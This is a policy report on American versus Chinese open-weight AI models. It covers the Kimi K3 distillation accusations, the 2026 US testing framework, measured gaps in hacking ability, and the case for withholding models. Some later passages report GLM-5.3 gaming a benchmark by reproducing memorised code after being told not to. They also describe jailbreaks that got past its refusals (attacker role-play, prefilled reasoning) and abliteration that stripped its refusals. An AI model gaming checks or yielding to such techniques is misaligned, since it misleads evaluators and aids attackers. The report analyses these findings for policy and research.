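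One argument for American open-weight models is that defenders sometimes need a capable model that won't refuse their requests. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the safeguards on closed frontier models blocked requests from Hugging Face's staff for help analysing the attack. According to the Manhattan Institute, the staff finished the work with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that they could run on their own servers. An American open-weight model would have done the job as well and kept the company from depending on a Chinese developer in an emergency.

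How much risk a public program adds depends on its target. If it only matched the Chinese models already online, it would add little. But Lambert wanted the best models in the world. If a program achieved that, the government would be publishing, or paying others to publish, open models more capable than any already available, and nobody could withdraw them after release.

Lambert proposed giving laboratories chips and talent "with the directive to release the models openly", but his text doesn't discuss testing models for dangerous abilities before release. Under that directive, a laboratory that found such abilities would have to publish the model anyway or break the terms of its funding. A funder could avoid this by paying for the tests and letting the laboratory keep its money if it withheld a model, but none of the proposals describes such a rule.

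The independent evaluation that the Manhattan Institute calls for is the clearest safeguard in any of the proposals, though its value would depend on the standard the evaluators used. A fixed limit on dangerous capabilities would sometimes block a model that was only slightly better than its Chinese rivals, and the country would miss its commercial goal. If the evaluators judged only marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond that of models already available, nearly every release would pass.

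## Has Chinese competition led Washington to protect open weights or restrict them?

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, announced Kimi K3. Six days later the White House accused the company of building it by covertly copying an American model. Officials were already discussing whether to limit open weights, and K3 made the question urgent.

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than four times as many as R1, and SiliconANGLE's *China’s Moonshot throws down the gauntlet with Kimi K3* (2026) calls it the largest open-weight model in the world. Even if Moonshot stored it in four bits per weight, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, K3 would need about 1,400 GB of memory, or 18 data-centre chips of the kind that can hold all of gpt-oss-120b on its own. Anyone can download K3, but few have the hardware to run it, so its openness matters mainly to hosting companies, large firms and other AI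 laboratories.

On many tests, K3 came just behind GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, then the flagship models of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. According to The Insider's Russian-language report *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, it beat the slightly older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on several tests, including programming tests, and cost several times less to use than its American rivals. Within days, Moonshot ran out of computing power and had to stop registering new customers.

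Moonshot sold access to K3 from the first day but held back the weights until 27 July. Axios cautioned in *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) that early benchmarks might overstate how reliably the model does real work, and outsiders could not yet inspect it. Lv reports in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (2026) that Moonshot then published the weights on Hugging Face with a technical report and some of its training software. Lv mentions no training data, so this report calls K3 open-weight, although Moonshot calls it open-source.

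### The accusation

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote on X on 22 July that the government had "information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable for the development of its K3 model". He said Moonshot had built an internal platform for this that switched between several ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. He added that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which American export rules keep from China, and had used others in Thailand.

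A day earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told Fox Business that the authorities were "finding watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones, according to AFP's *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*. A watermark here is a pattern in a model's output that identifies where the text came from. Watermarks would be good evidence, but Bessent did not say which models carried them or how the authorities had found them.

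Kratsios objected to covert, industrial-scale distillation of a competitor's closed model. But he called ordinary distillation, which developers use to make smaller and cheaper models, vital to open innovation, according to NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*.

The complaint predated K3. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Kratsios had warned of such campaigns in April, before a presidential trip to Beijing. In February, Anthropic had accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of creating more than 24,000 fake accounts and collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude, more than 3.4 million of which it attributed to Moonshot.

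Moonshot had not publicly responded by 23 July, according to *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026). The Chinese government had earlier called similar claims by American companies groundless.

### How good the evidence is

The evidence that Moonshot collected Claude's answers is fairly strong, though it comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude. Anthropic can see its own logs, and it described the abilities the fake accounts targeted, including coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. The number of exchanges it reported is large enough to matter, at more than four times the roughly 800,000 samples DeepSeek used to turn existing models into the small versions of R1.

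But Anthropic made that claim in February, and Fable was still new in July. The February figures therefore can't show that Moonshot trained K3 on Fable, though they do show a habit.

Most of the public evidence about K3 itself is that it tends to introduce itself as Claude. A screenshot of one such answer circulated soon after the launch. The Insider reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, then analysed the model's responses and found that a significant share of them also identified it as Claude. This suggests that K3's training data included text written by Claude. It doesn't show how the text got there, since people post a great deal of Claude's output on the public web, or which version of Claude wrote it.

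The timing makes it less likely that Fable was the main source. Some industry experts told reporters that too little time had passed between the two launches. One pseudonymous commentator claimed that Moonshot was already testing K3 internally in April or May, but nobody has confirmed this. However, a developer can add distilled examples in the last weeks of training, so Fable could still have made a smaller contribution.

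Distillation also can't explain K3's architecture. Moonshot AI's own model page, *Kimi-K3* (2026), describes a new architecture with two named components, Kimi Delta Attention and Attention Residuals. Claude's answers don't reveal how Claude is built, so Moonshot had to get its design elsewhere. Researchers who spoke to the South China Morning Post praised K3's technical innovations and noted the lack of evidence for the distillation claim (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

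The chip allegation is equally hard to check. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with the White House account (Stan, 2026, *White House*), but he wants to sell more chips abroad. Bloomberg had reported that Moonshot rents about 20,000 Nvidia chips from Alibaba. That is roughly ten times as many as DeepSeek used to train V3, so Moonshot had a lot of computing power even without Thailand. How many of the banned chips it had, if any, is not public.

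The public evidence supports the claim that Moonshot trained on Claude's output at some stage, but not yet the stronger claim that K3 is near the frontier because of Fable. The government may have better evidence, but it asked the public to trust that it does.

### What Washington could have done

Officials had several remedies in view, and they would have affected very different people.

Bessent said the government would consider imposing sanctions on Moonshot and adding it to the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of foreign companies that American firms can't supply with controlled goods without a licence. "Open source is not open season on American IP," he said. A listing would make it harder for Moonshot to buy American technology, but it wouldn't stop an American company from downloading K3. Full financial sanctions might deter American companies from hosting the model, although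 a host that only runs downloaded weights may have no dealings with Moonshot.

A ban on Chinese models would affect Americans who use them. It would need a rule for American products that contain a Chinese model, such as the coding model that Cursor built on Kimi K2.5. It would also be hard to enforce against companies that run the weights on their own servers.

Some officials had considered restricting open-weight models in general, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times as *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Such restrictions would have fallen mainly on American publishers, because Moonshot doesn't need Washington's permission to release weights online. They would have limited the next gpt-oss but left Moonshot's K3 available.

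Moonshot published on schedule, five days after Kratsios's post. From then on, no remedy could withdraw K3 from people who already had it.

### The letters and Anthropic's reply

Two industry letters defended open weights, on 22 and 24 July. Huang's letter, whose signers included Microsoft, IBM and Meta, warned against "premature restrictions". Huang and other technology executives argued that open-weight models benefit AI's long-term development and help make it more secure.

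The security argument for open weights is that defenders can adapt a model they control. Pierre Stock, a vice president at the French developer Mistral, told CNN that banks and other regulated firms use open models to build cyber defences suited to their own systems (*Open vs. closed*, 2026). Hugging Face's staff had just done something similar with a Chinese open model after the July break-in.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July, the day Moonshot released the weights. He wanted tighter controls on chips, action against distillation, and safety tests for capable models, whether open or closed, but he did not ask for a blanket ban.

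These measures would help Anthropic's business. With fewer chips and no access to Claude's answers, Chinese companies would find it harder to compete, and mandatory tests could delay free alternatives to Claude. The belief that a dangerous model can't be recalled is also a reason to lobby against open weights, so one commentator overstated the role of competition in telling Axios that the heads of American laboratories would have little reason to do so unless they feared their competitors.

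The companies defending open weights had as much to gain as their opponents. Free models compete with little of what they sell, Nvidia loses sales when export controls tighten, and Meta was about to publish Muse Glimmer.

Regardless of who benefits, the case against covert distillation is sound but has little to do with open weights. Moonshot would have broken Anthropic's terms in the same way if it had kept K3 closed. Open release increases the damage because everyone gets the copied ability, but the natural remedy is to punish the copying rather than the publishing. Chip controls also apply to both open and closed models.

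The letters are most persuasive against controls on all open weights, which would have restricted American developers but not their Chinese competitors. They are less persuasive against testing. Calling restrictions "premature" implies that they could be justified later, without specifying what evidence would justify them. NTIA had admitted in 2024 that such evidence might come too late.

Amodei's best proposal is testing, because the results would depend on what a model can do rather than who made it. The same test would still be harder for open models to pass, because downloaded weights lack the safeguards around a closed model. That difference is real, so a test can fairly reflect it.

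Washington can require Anthropic or Meta to submit a model for testing before release, but it can't require the Chinese developer Moonshot to do so. It could test a Chinese model only after the weights were public, and then limit who in America may use it. A testing rule would therefore catch dangerous American releases but miss the Chinese ones that prompted the debate, unless Beijing adopted a similar rule.

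### The August testing framework

The government had already begun to set up a form of testing. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It told agencies to develop a classified benchmark for hacking ability and to set a level above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Developers can then voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners.

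The order does not mention open weights. It defines covered models only by their hacking ability, so an open model that exceeded the threshold would be covered. The order also bars any reading of it as authorising a mandatory licence to develop, publish or distribute a model. Amodei's compulsory tests would need another legal basis, probably an act of Congress.

The exemption for open models came later, in a framework that officials described to AI companies at a closed meeting on 4 August. Press accounts differ on which models it exempts. Ramkumar (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that it covers open models made by American companies. Bloomberg's sources said that Chinese open-weight models would be exempt from the tests. CNN described an exemption for open models in general, as did Dahlkamp, Bordelon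 and Haslett (2026) in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*.

No official text is available to settle the question. The White House had not released its framework for testing AI models as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and the Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported that it did not intend to (*白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型*, 2026).

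The accounts are compatible, though. Ramkumar's sources said that only makers of closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability would submit them, so open models and Chinese models are exempt. The exemption hardly matters for Moonshot, because nobody expected a Beijing company to volunteer its unreleased model to the NSA. American evaluators can test K3 by downloading it, and CAISI and its British counterpart have already done so.

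The exemption matters more to Nvidia, Meta and other American publishers. OpenAI had delayed its latest models while officials finished the framework, and executives told Ramkumar that skipping the review would be risky even if it was voluntary. A company that publishes weights avoids the delay and the risk. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said at a conference in Las Vegas that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI, which had a "tremendous role".

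Exempting open models is hard to defend on safety grounds, because developers can't recall open weights and a check before release is therefore most valuable for open models. In practice, the exemption probably made little difference in August 2026, since the strongest American open models were well behind the closed ones and few if any would have reached the hacking threshold.

Officials seem to have relied on that. Xinhua reports that open-weight models might face review later if their capabilities increase sharply. This would work only if someone noticed the increase before the developer published the model, and exempt developers don't have to tell the government what they are about to release.

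Bloomberg had also reported that Bessent planned an independent regulator modelled on American stockbrokers' self-regulatory body, in which AI companies would have a large say. It was unclear whether the plan was part of the framework or would cover open models.

### The order against DeepSeek

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) took the firmest step against a Chinese developer of open weights. On 24 July, Secretary Markwayne Mullin signed an order that bars civilian federal agencies from buying DeepSeek's products and requires them to remove any they have. The order became public only in October, when the Federal Register published the notice. Agencies can ask for an exception, but ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) reports that requests were due within 60 days of the order's issuance. If the 60 days began when Mullin signed the order,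 they ended in September, four weeks before the notice was published.

K3 can't have been the main cause. Mullin acted on the recommendation of an inter-agency council under a 2018 supply-chain security law, and such a review takes longer than the eight days between K3's announcement and his signature. The restrictions go back to R1. The Pentagon's network agency began blocking DeepSeek on 28 January 2025, eight days after R1's release, and the Navy, NASA and the Commerce Department also barred it from government devices, according to NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*.

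DHS's reasons apply much more to DeepSeek's app than to its weights. The department noted that DeepSeek collects personal data when users register and keeps its servers in China, where the state has broad powers to inspect them. It added that anything officials typed could end up there. None of this happens when an agency runs the downloaded weights on its own machines. DHS also warned that the models themselves might contain malware, but the research it cited found flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app, as IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) describes.

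Yet the order also covers other companies' products "built using DeepSeek implementations", in NDTV Profit's words, so it applies even to software that never connects to China. Press accounts leave it unclear whether the order also covers models trained partly on text generated by R1, as some of Nvidia's open models were.

The order changes little outside civilian agencies. It excludes national security systems, which other authorities govern, and private citizens and companies may still download DeepSeek's models (TechRadar's *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*). It also applies only to DeepSeek, so an agency that removed R1 could replace it with K3 or Qwen without breaking the order, even though their hosted versions would be no better for data security.

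### The advisory and the chip rule

On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory on distillation. It named six Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to MeriTalk, the agencies accused them of extracting billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since late 2024, from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware.

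The agencies went further than Kratsios, writing that distillation campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop. The published figures don't obviously support this. If each of the 16 million exchanges Anthropic counted ran to 1,000 tokens, the total would be 16 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3. At 10,000 tokens each, it would still be about one per cent.

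Distilled text can affect a model far more than its volume suggests, because developers use it at the end of training, as DeepSeek did for the small versions of R1. "Core" may therefore be a fair description of its role in how these companies finish their models, but not of its role in the whole effort, which also requires trillions of tokens of other text, new designs and thousands of chips.

An advisory warns potential victims but does not penalize the companies it names. The administration does not appear to have carried out Bessent's threat to sanction Moonshot, and in November the two House committees were still recommending that the government punish illicit distillation.

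Washington turned to chip controls again in November with a rule on remote access, which means using restricted chips in another country over the internet without importing them. Kratsios had alleged something similar about Moonshot's servers in Thailand. Such controls don't restrict published weights or the people who use them. But if they work, they could reduce the supply of strong Chinese open models more than any other measure discussed here, because a company that can't rent enough chips would be unable to train another model like K3.

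### Whose open weights the policy favours

| Measure in 2026 | Whom it affects | Chinese open weights | American open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| June order and August framework | Closed American developers, by consent | Outside the tests | Exempt from the tests |
| DeepSeek order (signed July, public October) | Civilian agencies and their suppliers | DeepSeek's barred from agency systems | Possibly affected if built with DeepSeek's models |
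| Distillation advisory (September) | Nobody directly | Six developers named, no limit on use | None |
| Remote-access rule (November) | Users of restricted chips abroad | May slow future models | None |

As of early December 2026, none of these measures stopped American companies from publishing weights or private American users from downloading Chinese ones. In that limited sense, policy still favours open weights in general. But the government has actively supported only American models since the 2025 plan, and the bill pending in the House would write that preference into law.

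Chinese competition has pushed Washington in both directions. It gave officials a reason to consider limits, but it also made limits on American developers look self-defeating, since customers could switch to K3 the same day. So far the second effect has been stronger. Even the House committees most hostile to Chinese models asked for more American open weights and did not propose a general ban on private use.

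This protection is weak, however, because it consists of an unpublished framework, a voluntary program and an order that a president can revoke. It is also untested against an American open model whose hacking ability passes the government's classified threshold. The June order would class such a model as covered, while the August framework, according to press reports, would let the developer publish it without review.

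## Do rivals' releases leave room for restraint?

Once Chinese companies publish strong models, an American developer can argue that holding its own back achieves nothing:

1. A comparable model is already public.
2. Publishing one more therefore adds no risk.
3. Holding back costs influence, because developers and governments will build on a rival's model instead.
4. So the developer should publish.

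This argument applies to Muse Glimmer because it scored about as well on dangerous abilities as models people could already download. It applies to a company's best closed model only if open models have caught up. Several groups have measured whether they have caught up at hacking.

### How far open models trail on hacking

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 report from Britain's AI Security Institute, estimates that two Chinese open-weight models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro, were four to seven months behind closed models. The gap is the time between their release dates and those of closed models that had scored about the same. In 2025 the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months.

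The test included 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws. They ranged from work a data analyst could manage to work for people with ten years' experience in security. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

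The institute also had the models attack simulated networks. The main one has about 20 machines, and taking it over requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was less than seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of hacking ability. The headline range therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than it fits DeepSeek V4 Pro.

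AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few networks and can't tell whether a model stalled for lack of hacking skill or lack of persistence. The networks also have no active defenders. The institute made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It also warned that the result couldn't be used to predict whether open models would match the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

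Other groups have made similar measurements. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 and then its successor, GLM-5.3. According to The Decoder, Lyptus Research rated models by how long their hacking tasks take a human. The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests into an index and has published a version for hacking (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

| Who measured | Open models | Ability | Gap |
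|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 and 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | under 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | about 4 months |
| Lyptus Research | Open models in general | Hacking | 5.7 months |
| CAISI, September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | about 4 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open models since January 2026 | General | 4 months on average |

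The last figure comes from Epoch AI's general index and suggests that hacking isn't an area where open models lag unusually little.

These numbers describe past gaps, because nobody can measure today's gap until an open model catches up with today's closed models. According to *How far behind are open models?*, R1 matched OpenAI's o1-preview after 4.3 months, but it isn't obvious whether that was the gap in September 2024, when o1-preview came out, or in January 2025, when R1 matched it. Luck can also distort the figures, because the first model to pass a threshold often does so on a good run. If testers run more closed models than open ones, the closed models have more chances to be lucky, and the gap looks longer than it is.

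### The claim about GLM-5.3

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected defenders, through a program called Project Glasswing. The company worried mainly about exploits, which are working attacks on software flaws. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the model could combine partial exploits into complete attacks.

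On 29 September Anthropic reported that Zhipu's GLM-5.3, a model anyone could download, had abilities similar to Mythos Preview's. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview could (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*).

The main evidence is ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On a harder internal benchmark of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4%, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 solved none. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* gives Mythos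 Preview's score as 6% and Kimi K3's as zero. The difference between 4% and 6% on 100 tasks is too small to rank the two leaders, but GLM-5.3 was clearly ahead of the other open models.

CAISI had published its own assessment on 17 September. It called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and estimated that it trailed leading American systems by about four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Tom's Hardware also credits CAISI with the comparison to Mythos, but Fasano and colleagues present it as their own finding. The comparison is consistent with CAISI's estimate. Mythos Preview was four to five months old when Zhipu published GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, so a model four months behind the frontier should be about as good as Mythos Preview.

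Epoch AI's estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag fits less well, since it would put GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview. The choice of tests probably explains much of the difference. Epoch AI separates finding flaws from building exploits, and a model can be much better at one than the other. Sivesind (2026) reports in *Alert* that outside tests in June, two months before GLM-5.3, already put GLM-5.2 in roughly the same range as Anthropic's restricted model at finding flaws. GLM-5.2 could not yet build the harder exploits.

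Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with its April model, but by June Anthropic had a stronger one, Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, Zhipu reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and 78.0% for Mythos 5, according to CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*. The benchmark counts partial progress, so these scores are higher than the share of complete exploits. In a timed test, GLM-5.3 finished 105 attack-building tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while Mythos 5 finished 181 and 247. Nobody had verified these figures, but Zhipu had little reason to invent ones that put its own model behind.

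The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated attacks at least once, the best result it had seen from an open model, and refused none of the tasks. But in separate tests, the model kept reproducing code from memory after Irregular had told it not to. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that recalled code contributed to about 80% of the successful flaw-finding runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers published flaws will do better on a benchmark built from them than on new software. The same could be true of Mythos Preview, so this casts more doubt on both models' scores than on the comparison between them.

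Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since GLM-5.3 competes with Claude. That is a reason to prefer CAISI's figure, which supports Anthropic's main claim. In late 2026 a model comparable to April's best closed model was therefore public, at least for building exploits, but no public model was comparable to the best closed models of the autumn. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten attack scenarios in another Irregular assessment, though the scenarios were not identical to those used for GLM-5.3.

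### Whether one more release adds risk

The marginal-risk argument is that an attacker who already has GLM-5.3 gains little from a second model with the same scores. This is sound if the models are interchangeable, but models with equal scores may still differ in how much they cost to run.

Tom's Hardware argues that cost limits the danger of GLM-5.3 itself. An attacker would need to rent eight powerful Nvidia chips for about $30 an hour, and generating 100 million tokens would take eleven and a half days and cost $8,422. The article may understate the hardware needed, because it gives the size of the weights as 306 GB. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters, so its weights would take up about 744 GB at one byte per parameter.

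But the cost estimate assumes that eight chips serve one user at a time. Hosts share their machines among many customers, which lowers the cost per user. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token attack run on GLM-5.2 would cost about $46 at Zhipu's list price. That count probably includes text the model reads, which is cheaper to process than text it writes. Zhipu also published a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash. When Anthropic gave this model public information about two known flaws, it built a working exploit from them in eight hours for $20.40, with 20 minutes of human attention.

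An American model that had GLM-5.3's scores but ran on a single chip would reach many more people. It might also succeed where GLM-5.3 fails. Suppose each can exploit 12% of the flaws in some piece of software. If they can exploit the same flaws, the second model adds nothing. If their abilities are independent, an attacker with both can exploit:

*1 − (0.88 × 0.88) = about 23%*

Two models from different companies would probably fall somewhere between 12% and 23%, as they learn from much of the same text.

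One reply is that defenders gain from the new model too. Zhipu argued this for its own release, saying that small security teams and open-source maintainers need strong tools as much as large companies do. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders. An American model of equal ability would help organisations that can't use a Chinese one, which would include federal contractors if Congress adopts the House committees' proposals, and it would give attackers little they don't already have. The case for publishing is strongest for models that are no more capable than those already public and cost about as much to run.

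### What holding back costs

In June 2026 the US government blocked foreign access to Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended the model worldwide. According to the South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground*, this raised doubts about relying on American AI and created an opening for Zhipu abroad.

The episode supports the premise that restraint reduces influence, but the comparison is imperfect because Anthropic withdrew a service that customers already relied on, which is different from never publishing a model's weights. If anything, the suspension is an argument for some open American models, because nobody can switch off a downloaded copy. AISI lists this dependability among the benefits of open weights.

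A short delay does a lab much less harm, since developers adopted gpt-oss quickly even though it came out six months after R1. Gateway customers mostly choose cheap models that are good enough for their work, so a lab can win users without publishing its best model. The harm from holding back is therefore a good reason to publish a useful model, but it does little to justify publishing a frontier one.

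### How much time withholding buys

If a developer withholds a dangerous model instead of publishing it, attackers have to wait until a rival publishes an equivalent. The wait for a published model that matched Mythos Preview at building exploits was a little under five months, from April to the end of August. AISI calls this kind of window "preparation time".

This also shows a weakness in using the first premise to justify publishing a frontier model. Open models trail closed ones only because the leading developers keep their weights private. If Anthropic had published Mythos Preview in April, the gap would have closed immediately, and Zhipu could have built its next model on Anthropic's weights.

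Glasswing's members used the time to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. A flaw stops being dangerous only when someone has written a fix and users have installed it. In a hypothetical example, defenders find 2,000 flaws a month with a withheld model, and each takes three months to fix and install:

*flaws closed in time = 2,000 × (months bought − 3)*

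| Months until a rival publishes an equivalent | Flaws found | Flaws closed in time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| 8 | 16,000 | 10,000 |

Fixing still takes three months when the gap shrinks, so an eight-month gap leaves five months of protection and a four-month gap leaves one. AISI's finding that the gap had narrowed since 2025 therefore matters more than it would if protection shrank in proportion to the gap. By this measure, a gap of three months or less would give no protection.

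Fixes can even help attackers. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six versions of Firefox at about $1,000 each. It worked backwards from patches that had not yet reached users. Attackers who have such a model can use any fix that developers make public to work out how to attack users who have not yet installed it.

Withholding a model therefore helps most when defenders have access to it, the danger comes mainly from a backlog of old flaws that they can fix once, and a few operators control the software and update it quickly. It helps much less with devices that people rarely update. In Anthropic's tests, researchers working with GLM-5.3 found exploitable flaws in wireless drivers and network equipment, which often fall into this group. Biology is harder still, because five months is a short time to prepare vaccines or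 change how laboratories screen DNA orders.

Delaying the public release of a dangerous model by five months prevents the attacks it would have made possible during that time, even if defenders don't use the delay to prepare. But this benefit disappears if another company already sells the same ability without good controls.

### Which forms of restraint have weakened

A developer can show restraint by withholding a model's weights, releasing a weaker model, delaying release, or adding safeguards that users can't easily remove. Competition has affected these choices differently.

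American companies that sell closed models still withhold their best ones, but competitive pressure has led OpenAI and Meta to resume publishing less capable language models.

Releasing an open model weaker than the company's best has become the usual compromise, and it is probably the form of restraint most exposed to competition. An American open model wins few users if Chinese ones are better, so each improvement by a rival pushes companies to narrow the safety margin between their open and best models. Meta's margin was little more than two months by October 2026, but Google has kept its margin at about a year, which shows that a company can resist this pressure if it has other ways to compete.

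Developers still delay releases, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, but only for weeks or a few months. Meta published Muse Spark Open before its full evaluation report, perhaps because it was rushing to compete, though the report may have been late.

Safeguards that still work after a model is downloaded are the least developed of the four. Zhipu said it had added several layers of protection to GLM-5.3, but the systems that screen requests and monitor the model's work don't come with the weights, and neither did R1's filter. That leaves the model's training to refuse, which AISI says is often easy to reverse.

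Anthropic researchers got past GLM-5.3's refusals 64% of the time by asking it to play an autonomous attacker, and 92% of the time by writing the opening of its reasoning so that it continued from a decision to help. They reported that such attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards.

The researchers also tried abliteration, a method that finds the pattern in a model's internal activity associated with refusing and removes it from the weights. GLM-5.3 then refused only 6% of harmful requests and the Flash version 14%. Altering Flash took 2,200 chip-hours, or about $4,400. An attacker might not need to do this, since the unaltered model refused nothing in Irregular's test.

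Developers had not yet found reliable built-in safeguards, but competition seems to have made them harder to develop. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Zhipu trained GLM-5.3 to find software flaws and presented the result as an answer to Mythos. A company that advertises its model's hacking skill has little reason to remove that skill.

### Would safer American models displace riskier ones?

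Some supporters of American open models argue that publishing them is a safety measure. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, accepts that users can strip safeguards and that nobody can recall a released model. He opposes a ban because he thinks it would leave the world's open models to China. He argues that closed American models can't replace Chinese ones because businesses and researchers want cheap models that they can modify and run themselves.

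Hedlin thinks the United States is best placed to develop ways of removing dangerous abilities from open models and building guardrails that last, because it has strong safety researchers and, by one estimate, 75% of the world's computing capacity. New American releases would spread these methods, and Washington could share them with Beijing, much as it shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. He adds that China would be more likely to accept common rules for open models if the United States had frontier open models that the rules would also cover. Otherwise the rules could look like an attempt to hold back Chinese companies.

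He makes three proposals:

- The government would promise in advance to pay developers tens of billions of dollars for frontier open-weight models that meet set standards for performance and safety.
- Some federal agencies would prefer secure American open models when they buy AI, building on the Energy Department's Genesis Open Models Initiative.
- Closed developers would consider selling other American companies the right to train on their models' output.

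Paying only for models that meet a safety standard improves on Lambert's directive to release models openly, but a laboratory that withheld a dangerous model would still receive nothing.

The displacement part of the argument needs evidence that users leave a riskier model when a safer one appears. So far, developers who switch have mostly moved to Chinese models. The closest test of a switch the other way is gpt-oss, which was popular and carefully tested, but the Chinese share of new derivative models kept rising after its release. The share might have risen faster without gpt-oss, but the totals can't show this.

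Even if a safer American model took almost all of GLM-5.3's market share, GLM-5.3 would be no harder to misuse. A business that switched would no longer depend on a Chinese developer, and it might get better code. Criminals would have no reason to switch, because they want the most capable model with the weakest safeguards, and copies of GLM-5.3 would still be on Hugging Face and on thousands of disks.

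If displacement caused Chinese companies to lose users and money, they might publish fewer models, which could still reduce the supply of dangerous ones over time. They might equally publish stronger models to win users back.

Hedlin's case is therefore stronger where it relies on safety methods rather than market share. If American researchers found a safeguard that resisted removal without making a model much less useful, Chinese developers could adopt it regardless of whose models had more users. That would be a reason to fund this research before frontier releases, since a strong American model with removable safeguards would give attackers another option. His point about negotiations doesn't depend on market share either, though it would require America to build the kind of model that needs regulating.

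### Are Chinese developers holding back?

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and withheld the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safety controls. Meanwhile, it gave selected security partners access. Zhipu explained in the model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model's hacking ability had developed faster than the company expected. It also said it would reserve the most sensitive functions for verified users.

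This is real restraint that no American rule required, but it achieved very little. Two weeks is short compared with the five months that Anthropic's decision gave defenders. The limit on sensitive functions works only on Zhipu's own service, because the downloaded model refused almost nothing. The warning was also good publicity for a company that wanted customers to compare its model with Mythos.

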